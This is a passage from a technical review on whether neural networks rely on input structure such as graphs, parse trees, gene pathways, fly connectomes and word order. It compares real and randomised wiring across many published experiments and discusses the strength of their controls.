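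Whether a language model uses the graph also depends on the task. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) reports that altering the connections had no significant effect on language models for half of its datasets. Roman Empire was an exception, and training on it increased the attention between neighbours. The task there is to find a word's grammatical role, which depends on the words it is linked to.

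### Predicting links without text

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn from structure alone. They removed all text and left only node numbers. For each pair of nodes, the model saw a list of the nodes around each one and had to decide whether the pair was linked. Neither node appeared in the other's list, and guessing would be right half the time.

With neighbours up to two steps away, the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 81.9% over the four graphs before fine-tuning and 94.9% after. A model fine-tuned with text scored 96.3%, so text added little. The model may only have checked whether the same numbers appeared in both lists, but that is still a real use of structure, since papers with common neighbours are likely to be linked.

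The node numbers could also contain clues. Finkelshtein and colleagues give an example from Cora in which paper 133 is linked to papers 134 and 135. Randomly renumbering the nodes would rule out this explanation.

Without text, the untuned models classified nodes with about chance accuracy, and fine-tuning helped only a little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classes depend on what the nodes are about and hardly differ in graph structure.

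### Graphs encoded as tokens

G-Retriever, a system for answering questions about graphs, gives its language model each graph as both a written description and a single vector, called the graph token, which a graph network computes. In *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting*, Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which of these inputs Llama-2-7B uses when it serves as the language model.

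Without retraining, they replaced the token with one computed from another graph and, in a separate test, removed the written description. They also trained a version that used the same token for every question, independent of any graph. *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (2025) explains that such a baseline shows whether the graph network contributes anything beyond what a few trainable numbers would.

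| Benchmark | Original | Another graph's token | Constant token | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| SceneGraphs | 81.4% | 80.3% | 81.4% | 30.2% |
| WebQSP | 70.3% | 69.8% | 71.3% | 41.3% |

The graph token's content made little or no difference. Di Francesco and colleagues counted only changes of more than 2 points, because evaluating the same model again had changed its WebQSP score by 1 point. However, replacing the token with zeros lowered scores by 60 to 82 points. The tokens for different graphs were almost identical, so the model depended on what they had in common rather than on the differences between graphs.

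The model got most of its information about the graph from the description, though its performance may have dropped without the description partly because it had never been trained without one. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) found that some attention heads in language models connect the parts of a description that concern the same node, but only weakly.

*Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given graph tokens are more accurate than models given descriptions. Only the models given tokens had been trained for the task, so this result doesn't show that the tokens convey the graph better.

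### Knowledge graphs with false facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of entities joined by a relation, such as (child, at location, classroom). *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) trained models with real knowledge graphs and then altered every fact at test time. Two of the datasets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, consist of questions that require everyday knowledge or elementary science. The models for these combined BERT with a network that processed the graph. The other two, Last.FM and MovieLens, are for recommending music and films.

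Some alterations followed simple rules, such as replacing each relation with the least plausible one or linking an entity to another chosen at random. Another came from a program that learned to choose implausible relations while keeping the model's performance high. The table gives accuracy for the question datasets and AUROC for the others, using one model for each pair.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Last.FM | MovieLens |
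|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 53.4 | 62.0 | 50.8 | 91.3 |
| Real | 57.2 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Relations replaced by the learned program | 55.5 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 97.3 |
| Relations replaced by a simple rule | 52.2 | 67.6 | 56.2 | 97.5 |
| Edges rewired | 52.2 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 93.4 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 46.0 | 90.2 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model kept 97% of its accuracy with the learned alterations, but only 56% of its advantage over the baseline without a graph. Altering the graph with simple rules removed that advantage completely. The learned alterations show that a nonsensical graph can preserve performance, but not that most would. They also left the same entities linked, so they test only whether the model uses the relations on those links.

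Deleting the edges lowered scores below the baseline on three of the four datasets, presumably because the models had never learned to work without a graph. On OpenBookQA, deleting them hardly changed the score. Even when Raman and colleagues replaced the graph network's output with zeros, the model scored 66.4%, keeping 4.4 of the 6 points it had gained over the baseline. Most of that gain therefore didn't come from the facts in the graph at test time. Training with the extra network may have helped in some other way, as noise did in machine translation.

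A second recommendation model, KGCN, scored 56.0 on Last.FM with either real or rewired edges, but 51.0 with almost no edges. Its score depended on each item having neighbours, but not on which neighbours it had.

Newer systems often supply the facts as text. Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, gave GPT-4 either a human-written document or a randomly ordered list of the facts in it. On questions that required one fact, GPT-4 scored 59.2% with the document and 75.5% with the list. The researchers had generated the questions from the listed facts, which favours the list. But *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites studies in which systems that retrieve from a graph often did worse than systems that retrieve ordinary text.

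*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, Qwen3.5-35B, on 4,028 questions with four answer options. Each question came with five versions of a small graph from Wikidata, a public knowledge base. The options were the same for all five versions, but the right answer depended on the graph.

| Graph | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | The true answer | 60.9% |
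| Distracting entities of the same type added | The true answer | 59.3% |
| Distracting, highly connected entities added | The true answer | 59.9% |
| A necessary fact removed | "Insufficient information" | 54.6% |
| The answer replaced with a false one | The false answer | 42.4% |

A model that ignored the graph would give the same answer to all five versions. Its accuracies on the intact graph, the graph with a missing fact and the graph with a false answer could add up to at most 100%, because each of these three versions has a different right answer. Qwen's accuracies add up to 158%, so its answer changed with the graph on at least 29% of the questions.

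Part of this may be because the words "Unknown entity" gave the answer away. Pham and colleagues note that these words appeared in about 99% of the graphs with a missing fact. Without those graphs, the total for two versions is 103%, which proves that the model used the graph on at least about 3% of the questions. The true share could be much higher, because a model can respond to a change in the graph and still choose the wrong answer.

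## Does the exact wiring matter in networks built from parse trees, gene pathways or brain maps?

Designers sometimes use a known structure, such as the grammar of a sentence, a list of genes that work together or a map of an animal's brain, to decide which units in a network connect. To test whether the exact wiring matters, researchers build an otherwise identical network with arbitrary connections, train both and compare them. As with a retrained shuffle, the result doesn't show what a particular trained network relies on.

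A gene list or a brain map is the same for every example, so it contains no information about any individual label. The task's need for it, as defined earlier, is zero bits. It can still be useful, as convolution is for images, if it makes a good solution easier to find from limited data. A parse tree, which shows how the words of a sentence group into phrases, differs between sentences. But a program can usually work it out from the ordered words, and a powerful enough model could do the same.

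### Trees that ignore grammar

A tree-based encoder merges the vectors of neighbouring words or phrases in pairs until one vector represents the whole sentence. For "the dog chewed the bone", an encoder that follows the parse tree merges "the" with "dog" and "the" with "bone", then "chewed" with "the bone", and finally "the dog" with "chewed the bone".

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, replaced parse trees with trees that follow a fixed rule. A balanced tree repeatedly splits the sentence in half. A left-branching tree merges the first two words and then adds one word at a time, and a right-branching tree does the same from the end. All three keep the words in order. The table gives averages over five training runs, as accuracy for the first seven tasks and BLEU for the last three. In the tree models in the table, a recurrent network first reads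 the sentence in both directions and produces the vectors that the tree merges. The last column gives results for a recurrent network without a tree.

| Task | Parse | Balanced | Left | Right | No tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Positive or negative review | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Number of stars in a review | 49.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
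| Type of encyclopedia entry | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| SNLI | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Missing conjunction | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
| Paraphrasing | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| English–Chinese translation | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

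Balanced trees beat parse trees on seven of the ten tasks and trailed by 0.2 points on two. Right-branching trees did best on all three tasks that involve writing a sentence. Most of the differences are small, though, and the balanced trees' lead depends on the underlying recurrent network, which may have learned some grammar. Without that network, parse trees beat balanced trees on seven tasks, by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

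Shi and colleagues attribute the results to the number of merges between the important words and the final vector. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word is five merges away. In a right-branching tree, the first word is one merge away and the last word is 31. Right-branching trees suit a network that writes a sentence from left to right, because the early words matter most when a mistake at the start leads to errors in the words that follow. When the important words could be anywhere, a balanced tree keeps all of them fairly close.

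To test this, they built random trees that ranged from left-branching to balanced. On three tasks, scores generally rose as the trees became shallower. Grammar can't be the reason, since none of these trees followed it. But depth isn't the whole explanation, because right-branching trees are as deep as left-branching ones and still scored 7.5 points higher at reproducing sentences. In another experiment, an attention layer read all the vectors in the tree directly, which gave every word a short path to the output. All four kinds of tree and the network without a tree then scored between 72.1% and 72.5% at identifying the relation between two nouns.

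*A Tree-based Decoder for Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result for a network that generates a tree along with each English translation. Translating from Japanese, the network scored 23.1 BLEU with balanced trees, 21.6 with parse trees and 22.7 with parse trees stripped of their grammatical labels. Wang and colleagues suggest that parse trees make it harder to produce a sentence of the right length, because sentences with the same number of words can have trees of very different depths. The comparison somewhat favours the balanced trees, because each sentence had two versions of its balanced tree, which doubled the training data.

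Shi and colleagues point to evidence that recurrent networks learn some grammar from ordinary tasks, in which case a parse tree would largely repeat what the network has already learned. They don't conclude that grammar is useless to a network.

### Random gene pathways

A pathway is a group of genes that take part in the same biological process. Many networks that predict disease from gene activity have one unit per pathway and connect it only to that pathway's genes. PASNet, which predicts how long cancer patients will survive, has 4,359 genes and 574 pathways but only about 1% of the possible connections between them. Using so few connections is meant to prevent overfitting, since medical datasets often contain thousands of genes and only a few hundred patients.

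Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, compared 15 published models of this kind with versions that had random connections. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if gene $i$ belongs to pathway $j$, and 0 otherwise. Their main randomisation replaces these values with new ones $a'_{ij}$ such that

$$\sum_i a'_{ij} = \sum_i a_{ij} \quad \text{for every pathway } j,$$

so each pathway keeps its number of genes and the network stays equally sparse. They trained each version on 20 random divisions of the data. Where the original designers had published their settings, the random version used them too, which should favour the real pathways if anything.

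The difference was not statistically significant in 12 models, and random connections did significantly better in the other three. The table shows those three first, then three of the 12 with no significant difference. The C-index is the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order of survival, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Predicts | Measure | Real pathways | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
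| PathDNN | Response to drugs | $R^2$ | 0.801 ± 0.007 | 0.806 ± 0.007 |
| DeepKEGG | Return of cancer | AUROC | 0.892 ± 0.088 | 0.897 ± 0.090 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 ± 0.081 | 0.645 ± 0.086 |
| P-NET | State of a cancer | AUROC | 0.899 ± 0.021 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| PASNet | Long or short survival | AUROC | 0.600 ± 0.067 | 0.608 ± 0.065 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUROC | 0.974 ± 0.062 | 0.974 ± 0.064 |

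The three wins are tiny. DeepKEGG's comes mostly from one of six kinds of cancer, where the score rose from 0.951 to 0.973. The 20 divisions also reuse the same patients, so the runs are not independent and the p-values are probably too low. The ties don't show that real and random wiring work equally well. P-NET, for instance, scored slightly lower in all three random versions, which differed in which connections Caranzano and colleagues randomised, and 20 runs could miss a real loss of a point. PINNet's tie is weak evidence about pathways because the model also has a fully connected part that receives every gene, so it can bypass the pathway layer. Still, if biological knowledge gave these models a large advantage, it should have shown up in at least some of the 15.

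To check whether their first set of random connections was typical, Caranzano and colleagues drew 30 new sets for five of the models and trained each set 20 times. The first set was typical. They also removed the most predictive genes step by step, in case these had masked a benefit from the pathways, but the pathway and random versions still performed similarly.

Next, they varied the proportion of missing connections from 60% to 99% in the same five models. The pathways' original sparsity was never significantly better than the best alternative, and in two models it was significantly worse. They chose the best level on the test data, which favours the alternatives. The main comparison doesn't support the paper's title either, because both versions were equally sparse. It shows that random sparse connections work about as well as real ones, but not that sparsity is why either works.

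The null model may also have hidden a benefit of the real wiring. The randomisation preserves the number of genes in each pathway but not the number of pathways for each gene. Genes that belong to many pathways lose most of their extra connections, and genes that belong to none can gain some. Random wiring may therefore give the network useful genes that the databases leave out, which could offset the loss of a meaningful grouping. A randomisation that also kept each gene's number of pathways would separate the two effects.

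### What the pathway models identify

Researchers also use these models to find genes involved in a disease. Caranzano and colleagues ranked the inputs by importance in four models, using versions with real and random pathways. DeepKEGG's top 100 inputs included 21 that a database of disease genes listed as related to tumours when the model used real pathways, and 20 when it used random ones. In both versions of PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes were significantly more important than other genes. The rankings from the real and random versions had a correlation of 0.4 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN.

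The random versions therefore identified known disease genes about as often as the real pathways did, but not necessarily the same genes. Correlations of 0.4 and 0.56 leave a lot of disagreement, and it is unclear how much of that disagreement comes from the wiring without the correlation between two training runs on the real pathways. The comparison also covers only individual genes, not the units they connect to. Such a unit can point to a biological process only if it represents a real pathway.

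Some papers that introduced pathway models also ran a randomised control. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (2023), a study of inflammatory bowel disease, reports that real pathways did no better than the same number of random connections. Only a third of the genes in its data belonged to a listed pathway.

*HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline* (2026) reports a benefit from the real connections. Shuffling them at equal sparsity increased the squared error for most of the cognitive tests the model predicted, and the increase was clear for two of them. But on both of those tests, some altered networks had a slightly lower average absolute error than the original. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the real connections may have prevented a few large mistakes without improving the typical prediction.

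### Deleting a gene graph

Other models use a graph of interactions between genes. Every patient has the same graph, with that patient's measurements at the nodes. Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues (2025), in *Informed, but Not Always Improved*, examined two recent models of this kind that classify cancers into subtypes. They deleted a growing share of the edges and measured accuracy over 10 runs each time. Accuracy hardly changed, even with no edges left. The largest drop was 1.4%, in one version of one model. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the measurements and no graph, did better than both models.

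One of the models, which Coşkun and colleagues call Li24, also has a branch that processes the measurements without the graph. Its designers had reported a gain of more than 5 points over an ordinary network, but that network had three hidden layers and the branch in Li24 had two. When Coşkun and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers, it did about as well as Li24. Much of the reported gain may therefore have come from the difference in the number of layers.

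The second model, MPK-GNN, has a similar branch. With this branch, the model remained accurate after 1.6 times as many false edges as real ones were added to the graph, but without it, most training runs failed. A part of the network that ignores the graph can therefore hide damage to the part that uses it.

The positive control used artificial data with a graph of two fully connected groups of 16 nodes. In each example, the values in one group came from a slightly different distribution, and the task was to identify that group. The two distributions overlapped by about 90%, so combining nodes within a group gave much more information than a single node. Graph networks beat models without the graph, but lost their advantage when all the edges were removed. They still performed well with 30% of the edges removed, but adding false edges could do more harm. Accuracy fell to chance, about 50%,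 when the number of false edges added was at least 80% of the number of real ones.

This graph was also the same for every example. It was useful but not necessary, because a model could in principle learn from the labels which nodes belong together.

Coşkun and colleagues also describe a contrary result from an earlier model, EMOGI, which predicts which genes contribute to cancer. Its performance fell substantially when its designers rewired the gene graph while preserving each node's degree. The results may differ because EMOGI classifies genes, and each gene has its own neighbours, which can be evidence about its role. Models that classify patients use the same edges for every patient.

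### A fly's brain under stricter controls

A connectome is a map of the connections between an animal's neurons. Dhiman's study, mentioned earlier for its rewiring, used a model of the fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The model had only 734 trainable parameters because many connections shared them. The task was to judge the direction of a moving edge.

Dhiman started with an apparently large advantage for the fly's wiring, then removed possible causes one at a time. Each number in the table is the alternative network's loss or average activity minus the fly network's, so a positive number means the fly network's value was lower.

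| Starting weights | Alternative wiring | Training steps | Difference in loss | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a trained fly network | Random | 5 | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| | Random | 10 | 0.058 | 0.640 |
| Random, same for both | Random | 5 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| | Random | 10 | −0.002 | 0.020 |
| Random, same for both | Degrees preserved | 5 | 0.000 | −0.011 |
| | Degrees preserved | 10 | −0.002 | −0.009 |

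In the first comparison, both networks started with weights that earlier training had adapted to the fly's wiring, so the random network had to undo that adaptation before it could catch up. After five more steps, the gap in loss had shrunk by two thirds. When both networks started from the same random weights, the gap disappeared.

Changing the starting weights reduced the gap in activity from 1.206 to 0.032, and degree-preserving rewiring then removed only the small remainder, although Dhiman credits the rewiring with removing the gap. Five rewired graphs gave much the same result.

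### Had either network learned the task?

The correct output for an edge moving at angle $\theta$ is the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. A network that always outputs $(0, 0)$ has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta\big) = 0.5$$

for every angle. Because the six angles in the experiment were evenly spaced, no other constant answer does better. After five steps from random weights, the fly's network had an average loss of 0.516 and the rewired ones 0.517. (The formula printed in the paper adds the two squared errors instead of averaging them, which would give a constant zero a loss of 1. But standard software averages them, and losses this close to 0.5 suggest that Dhiman's code did too.)

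If so, neither network had learned anything about direction. Even the fly's network with trained starting weights only reached losses of 0.514 and 0.499. The random network beside it went from 0.698 to 0.557, which could mean its outputs were just shrinking towards zero.

Two networks that have not learned a task will score the same whatever their wiring. The study therefore provides good evidence that unequal starting weights can create a false advantage, but hardly any about whether a fly's wiring helps a trained network. Dhiman acknowledges that the results cover only early learning and that the rewiring was partial.

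### Judging a model by its neurons

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, had fully trained 50 networks with this wiring to estimate motion in film sequences. They compared the artificial neurons with recordings from flies in 26 earlier studies. Some neurons respond more when light gets brighter, and others when it gets darker. For all 32 cell types with a known preference, the typical response across the networks showed the same preference as in the fly. Networks that estimated motion better also tended to have more realistic neurons.

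The wiring clearly mattered for predicting neural activity. Networks given only which types of cell connect, and not which individual cells, predicted it poorly. Training mattered too. With the full connectome but random parameters, the networks still correctly predicted the preference for light or dark, but not the responses to motion.

These results are compatible with a tie in task performance. Lappalainen and colleagues note that networks with very different connections can perform the same computation. A test that measures only task accuracy can't show whether a network performs it the way a fly does.

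### Longer training on other tasks

The evidence on task performance after longer training is mixed. *The structure dilemma in biological and artificial neural networks* (2021) reports that networks with a roundworm's wiring reached 90% to 93% accuracy, but random structures did about as well. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* (2026) compared human brain wiring with random wiring in six prediction tasks. It found no significant difference in performance after 10 populations of 100 networks had evolved over 3,000 generations for each task and wiring.

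*Brain topology improved spiking neural network for efficient reinforcement learning* (2024) reports an advantage for brain wiring on four control tasks. But the comparison favours brain wiring, because it sets the best of three brain-derived designs against a single random network that matched only the numbers of regions and connections.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*. They trained networks to control a simulated fly's body, a task similar to one the real brain performs. The table gives the error in the fly's heading, in degrees.

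| Wiring | Slow, straight | Fast, straight | Fast, gentle turn | Fast, sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly's brain | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary network, no graph | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

The fly's network had another advantage. Its connections had different strengths and signs taken from the real brain, while every connection in the rewired and random networks had a strength of one. Jin and colleagues report that the fly's wiring still performed better when its connections were equally strong. The choice of null model matters here too. On the sharp turn, the fly's advantage was 117 degrees over random wiring but only 5 degrees over the degree-preserving wiring.

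*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (Cho, Kang and Kim, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the fly's wiring matters, though on tasks that no fly performs. It used the nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, and learned a separate weight for each connection. Its rewiring was also far more thorough than Dhiman's. If each swap changes two randomly chosen edges, the share of edges untouched after $k$ swaps per edge is about $e^{-2k}$. This is 72% for Dhiman's one swap per six edges, but less than 0.01% for the five swaps per edge that Cho and colleagues made. About 0.6% of the original connections were present in their rewired graphs, presumably because later swaps recreated most of them by chance.

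In one task, the networks had to add two numbers with a total of at most 100. On sums not seen in training, networks with the fly's wiring averaged 92.8% and the rewired networks 67.9%. Always giving the same answer would score 0.5%, so both kinds of network had learned a good deal. Training runs varied widely, and the worst run with the fly's wiring scored 78.8%.

In the other task, the networks received signals for two events on a fly's legs and had to match each order of events with the right description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Cho and colleagues tried four placements of the input and output units, and the fly's wiring averaged 61.6% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for rewired networks. At one placement, the fly's wiring scored 71.4%, while the best of 20 rewired networks scored 58.9%. This gives a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048, the lowest possible with 20 rewired networks.

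They had developed their training settings at that placement, so the score there may be somewhat inflated. A fully connected network with the same number of weights scored only 8.7%, below chance, so the settings may not have suited every design equally. But neither point easily explains why the fly's wiring also did better at the other three placements.

The rewired graphs preserved every neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections, so those numbers can't explain the advantage, but rewiring did change other properties. About 30% of connections in the fly have a partner running in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5% after rewiring. The shortest routes from the sensory neurons to the output units averaged 2.6 connections in the fly and 1.4 after rewiring. Two-way connections might help a network retain information from one step to the next. If so, an otherwise random graph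 with equally many of them could do as well as the fly's. Cho and colleagues propose testing against null models that preserve such properties next.

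## Can a network that ignores its structure be trained to use it?

A trained network that ignores the structure of its input may be unable to use it, or may just not have learned to. To find out which, researchers can change the training and test again. If the same architecture then uses the structure, as Llama did in predicting links from node numbers alone, it had the capacity all along. If many attempts fail, the architecture becomes a more likely cause, but failures can't prove that it is incapable, because untried data or settings might work. Only a mathematical argument can prove that, such as the one showing that Deep Sets models discard order.

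Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this reasoning into a method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They took language models that did well on a standard benchmark but badly on a harder variant, trained them briefly on examples of the variant, and tested them on both. If the gap closes, the original training data probably lacked variety, whereas if nothing changes, the problem is more likely to be in the model itself.

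Even when training closes the gap, researchers need to check that the model improved for the right reason. With only 100 training examples, one model learned to handle sentences about quantities, but three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the same test. The model also became less accurate on the original benchmark.

The sentence pairs mentioned earlier come from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). A typical pair is "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues compared models that can use word order with models that cannot. They trained the models to recognise paraphrases on QQP alone, then on QQP with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added.

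| Model | PAWS accuracy, trained on QQP | With PAWS pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words and adjacent word pairs | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DecAtt, which matches words between sentences regardless of order | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| BERT | 33.5% | 85.0% |

Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, so DecAtt's gain of 34 points isn't evidence that it learned to use word order. BERT's score is evidence that BERT did learn to use it, and BERT lost no accuracy on QQP.

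On a second set of pairs, from Wikipedia, DecAtt scored 57%, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Another 656,000 training pairs didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues gave DecAtt word vectors from a recurrent network, which depend on the surrounding words, its accuracy rose to 69%, and to 89% with the extra pairs. The original architecture had therefore been the obstacle. The rise from 69% to 89% also shows that one could easily underestimate a capable model by training it on too little data.

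### Translations that need the picture

Models that translated complete captions mostly ignored the photographs. Li, Ataman and Sennrich (2021), in *Vision Matters When It Should*, tested whether the data caused this. They removed English captions with gendered nouns such as "king" and had a commercial system translate the rest into Turkish, which uses "o" for both "he" and "she". They then trained models to translate the Turkish back into English with the original photograph as an additional input. Their dataset, AmbigCaps, has about 1.2 gendered pronouns per caption, compared with 0.13 in Multi30K.

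One of their models had the same gated design as the model that ignored the image in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how often the translations had the right gender.

| Data for training and testing | Text-only model | Gated model, right image | Gated model, unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30K, Turkish to English | 67.0% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
| AmbigCaps | 73.9% | 80.9% | 64.4% |

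On Multi30K, the gated model beat the text-only model even with the wrong images, so its advantage hardly depended on having the right ones. On AmbigCaps, the wrong images lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points. The architecture could therefore use images but had not learned to from Multi30K. A second design gave similar results.

The improvement seems to have happened for the right reason, since the images helped with the pronouns, where the Turkish text lacked information. But the images contributed only the 7 points by which the gated model beat text alone. The rest of the 16.5-point drop is harm from false information. Li and colleagues also can't rule out that the pictures of men and women differ in other ways, in which case the model may infer gender partly from the setting. And AmbigCaps is three times the size of Multi30K, so the datasets differ in more than ambiguity.

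On the Turkish version of Multi30K, hiding random words in the captions made the second design more dependent on images. Wrong images then lowered its score by 0.90 BLEU instead of 0.25, but its score with the right images fell from 51.3 to 50.8.

### Shorter image vectors and earlier layers

Qi and colleagues, who had found that shuffling LLaVA's image tokens barely lowered its benchmark scores, changed the model but kept its training data the same. They measured the effect on 2DS, their benchmark of the simple drawings mentioned earlier, which has 500 pictures of two to six objects and 3,000 questions. Half of the questions are about an object's position in the picture, and half are about the positions of objects relative to each other, such as "Is the circle below the square?" They used the drawings only to test LLaVA, not to train it.

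Qi and colleagues retrained the model after each of two changes. The first rescaled the image vectors to roughly the average length of text vectors, 0.83. The second added vectors from earlier layers of the image encoder, which may contain more local detail than the final layer.

| Model | Place in the picture | Relative position | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA 1.5 | 76.3% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
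| Rescaled vectors | 79.6% | 39.0% | 59.3% |
| Rescaled vectors and earlier layers | 83.4% | 46.2% | 64.8% |

Rescaling probably adds little capacity. The projector could have produced shorter vectors without it if training had scaled down its last layer's weights, so rescaling mainly affects which weights training produces. Its benefit is also modest, at 80 questions out of 3,000, and accuracy fell slightly on relative questions about shapes. Adding earlier layers is different because it can supply information that the final layer has lost.

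To find out why the scores rose, Qi and colleagues measured how evenly the language model spreads its attention over the image tokens, where 1 is a perfectly even spread. Rescaling raised this from 0.76 to 0.90 on 2DS, and adding the earlier layers lowered it to 0.72. They conclude that the first model searches the image using the tokens' positions, while the second relies on layout information inside the vectors.

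But attention doesn't show which signal the answers depend on. Repeating the shuffle on the retrained models would be a better check, but Qi and colleagues don't report doing this. If rescaling taught the model to use token order, shuffling should now hurt its performance more than before. If the second model gets the layout from inside the vectors, as most of the models that Cui and colleagues studied largely did, shuffling should still have little effect, even though the model now answers spatial questions better.

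In later work on the same kind of model, *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports better results on several spatial benchmarks with rotary embeddings that preserve the two dimensions of the image.

### Training a model to reject scrambled text

Another approach is to train on scrambled text and penalise the model for treating it as normal. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried making models less confident on meaningless text and letting them reject it. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, developed the idea of letting models reject scrambled text. They added one scrambled example for every normal one and gave it a new label, "invalid". They moved single words in some examples and chunks of two or three words in others.

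After training on MNLI to label scrambled examples invalid, BERT did so for 99.2% of examples whose first text had all its words scrambled and 94.5% of those scrambled in three-word chunks. It labelled only 1.4% of normal examples invalid. It also rejected scrambled examples from ANLI, a dataset it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy on normal text stayed about the same.

In an ordinary shuffling test, this model would seem to depend almost completely on word order. But a model could get the same result by combining a detector with a classifier $g$ that uses only the words:

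$$f(C, S) = \begin{cases} \text{invalid} & \text{if } S \text{ looks scrambled,} \\ g(C) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Training a model to pass a shuffling test is risky because the model can learn to detect shuffled input without using order to answer anything. Its accuracy on scrambled text would be close to zero, but it would give the same answer for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" because both look normal.

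A better check uses intact sentences for which the correct answer depends on structure. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used HANS, a test designed to catch models that assume one sentence implies another whenever the second repeats words from the first. For example, "the dog near the man barked" contains "the man barked" but doesn't imply it. On examples of this type where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, BERT's accuracy rose from 0.6% to 38.1%, and it stayed above 99% where it does follow. On examples that repeat a whole clause, the rise was only from 2.7% to 11.5%.

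The training seems to have taught BERT more than detection, though it still got most of these examples wrong. Some of the gain could also come from BERT answering "invalid", if that was counted as "does not follow". Al-Negheimish and colleagues say the mechanism is unclear, including whether the position embeddings play any part.

The method worked less well on SWAG, where a model chooses the most likely ending for a scene. Scrambling the endings lowered accuracy to near chance, but scrambling the sentence before them still had little effect. The models hardly needed that sentence, since a model that never saw it could answer 60% of the questions correctly.

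Pham and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. They first trained models on artificial tasks resembling CoLA, and the models improved on most GLUE tasks, but according to Al-Negheimish and colleagues, accuracy on scrambled text remained well above chance. Better accuracy on normal text is stronger evidence of useful learning than a collapse on scrambled text, because learning to detect scrambling can't by itself improve accuracy on normal text.

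### Captions that change without becoming wrong

The same problem affects CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) describes NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with reordered captions as wrong answers. Since every reordered caption was wrong, a model could succeed by recognising which captions had been altered.

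Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding captions that were reordered but still correct. For a picture captioned "the crouched cat and the open door", the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the added correct caption is "the open door and the crouched cat". The model should score both correct captions above the wrong one.

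| Model | Original beats wrong caption | Both correct captions beat it | Only one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.5% | 49.6% | 21.7% |
| NegCLIP | 70.9% | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues, wrong alterations only | 74.3% | 60.5% | 25.1% |
| Kamath and colleagues, wrong and correct alterations | 73.2% | 61.1% | 22.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

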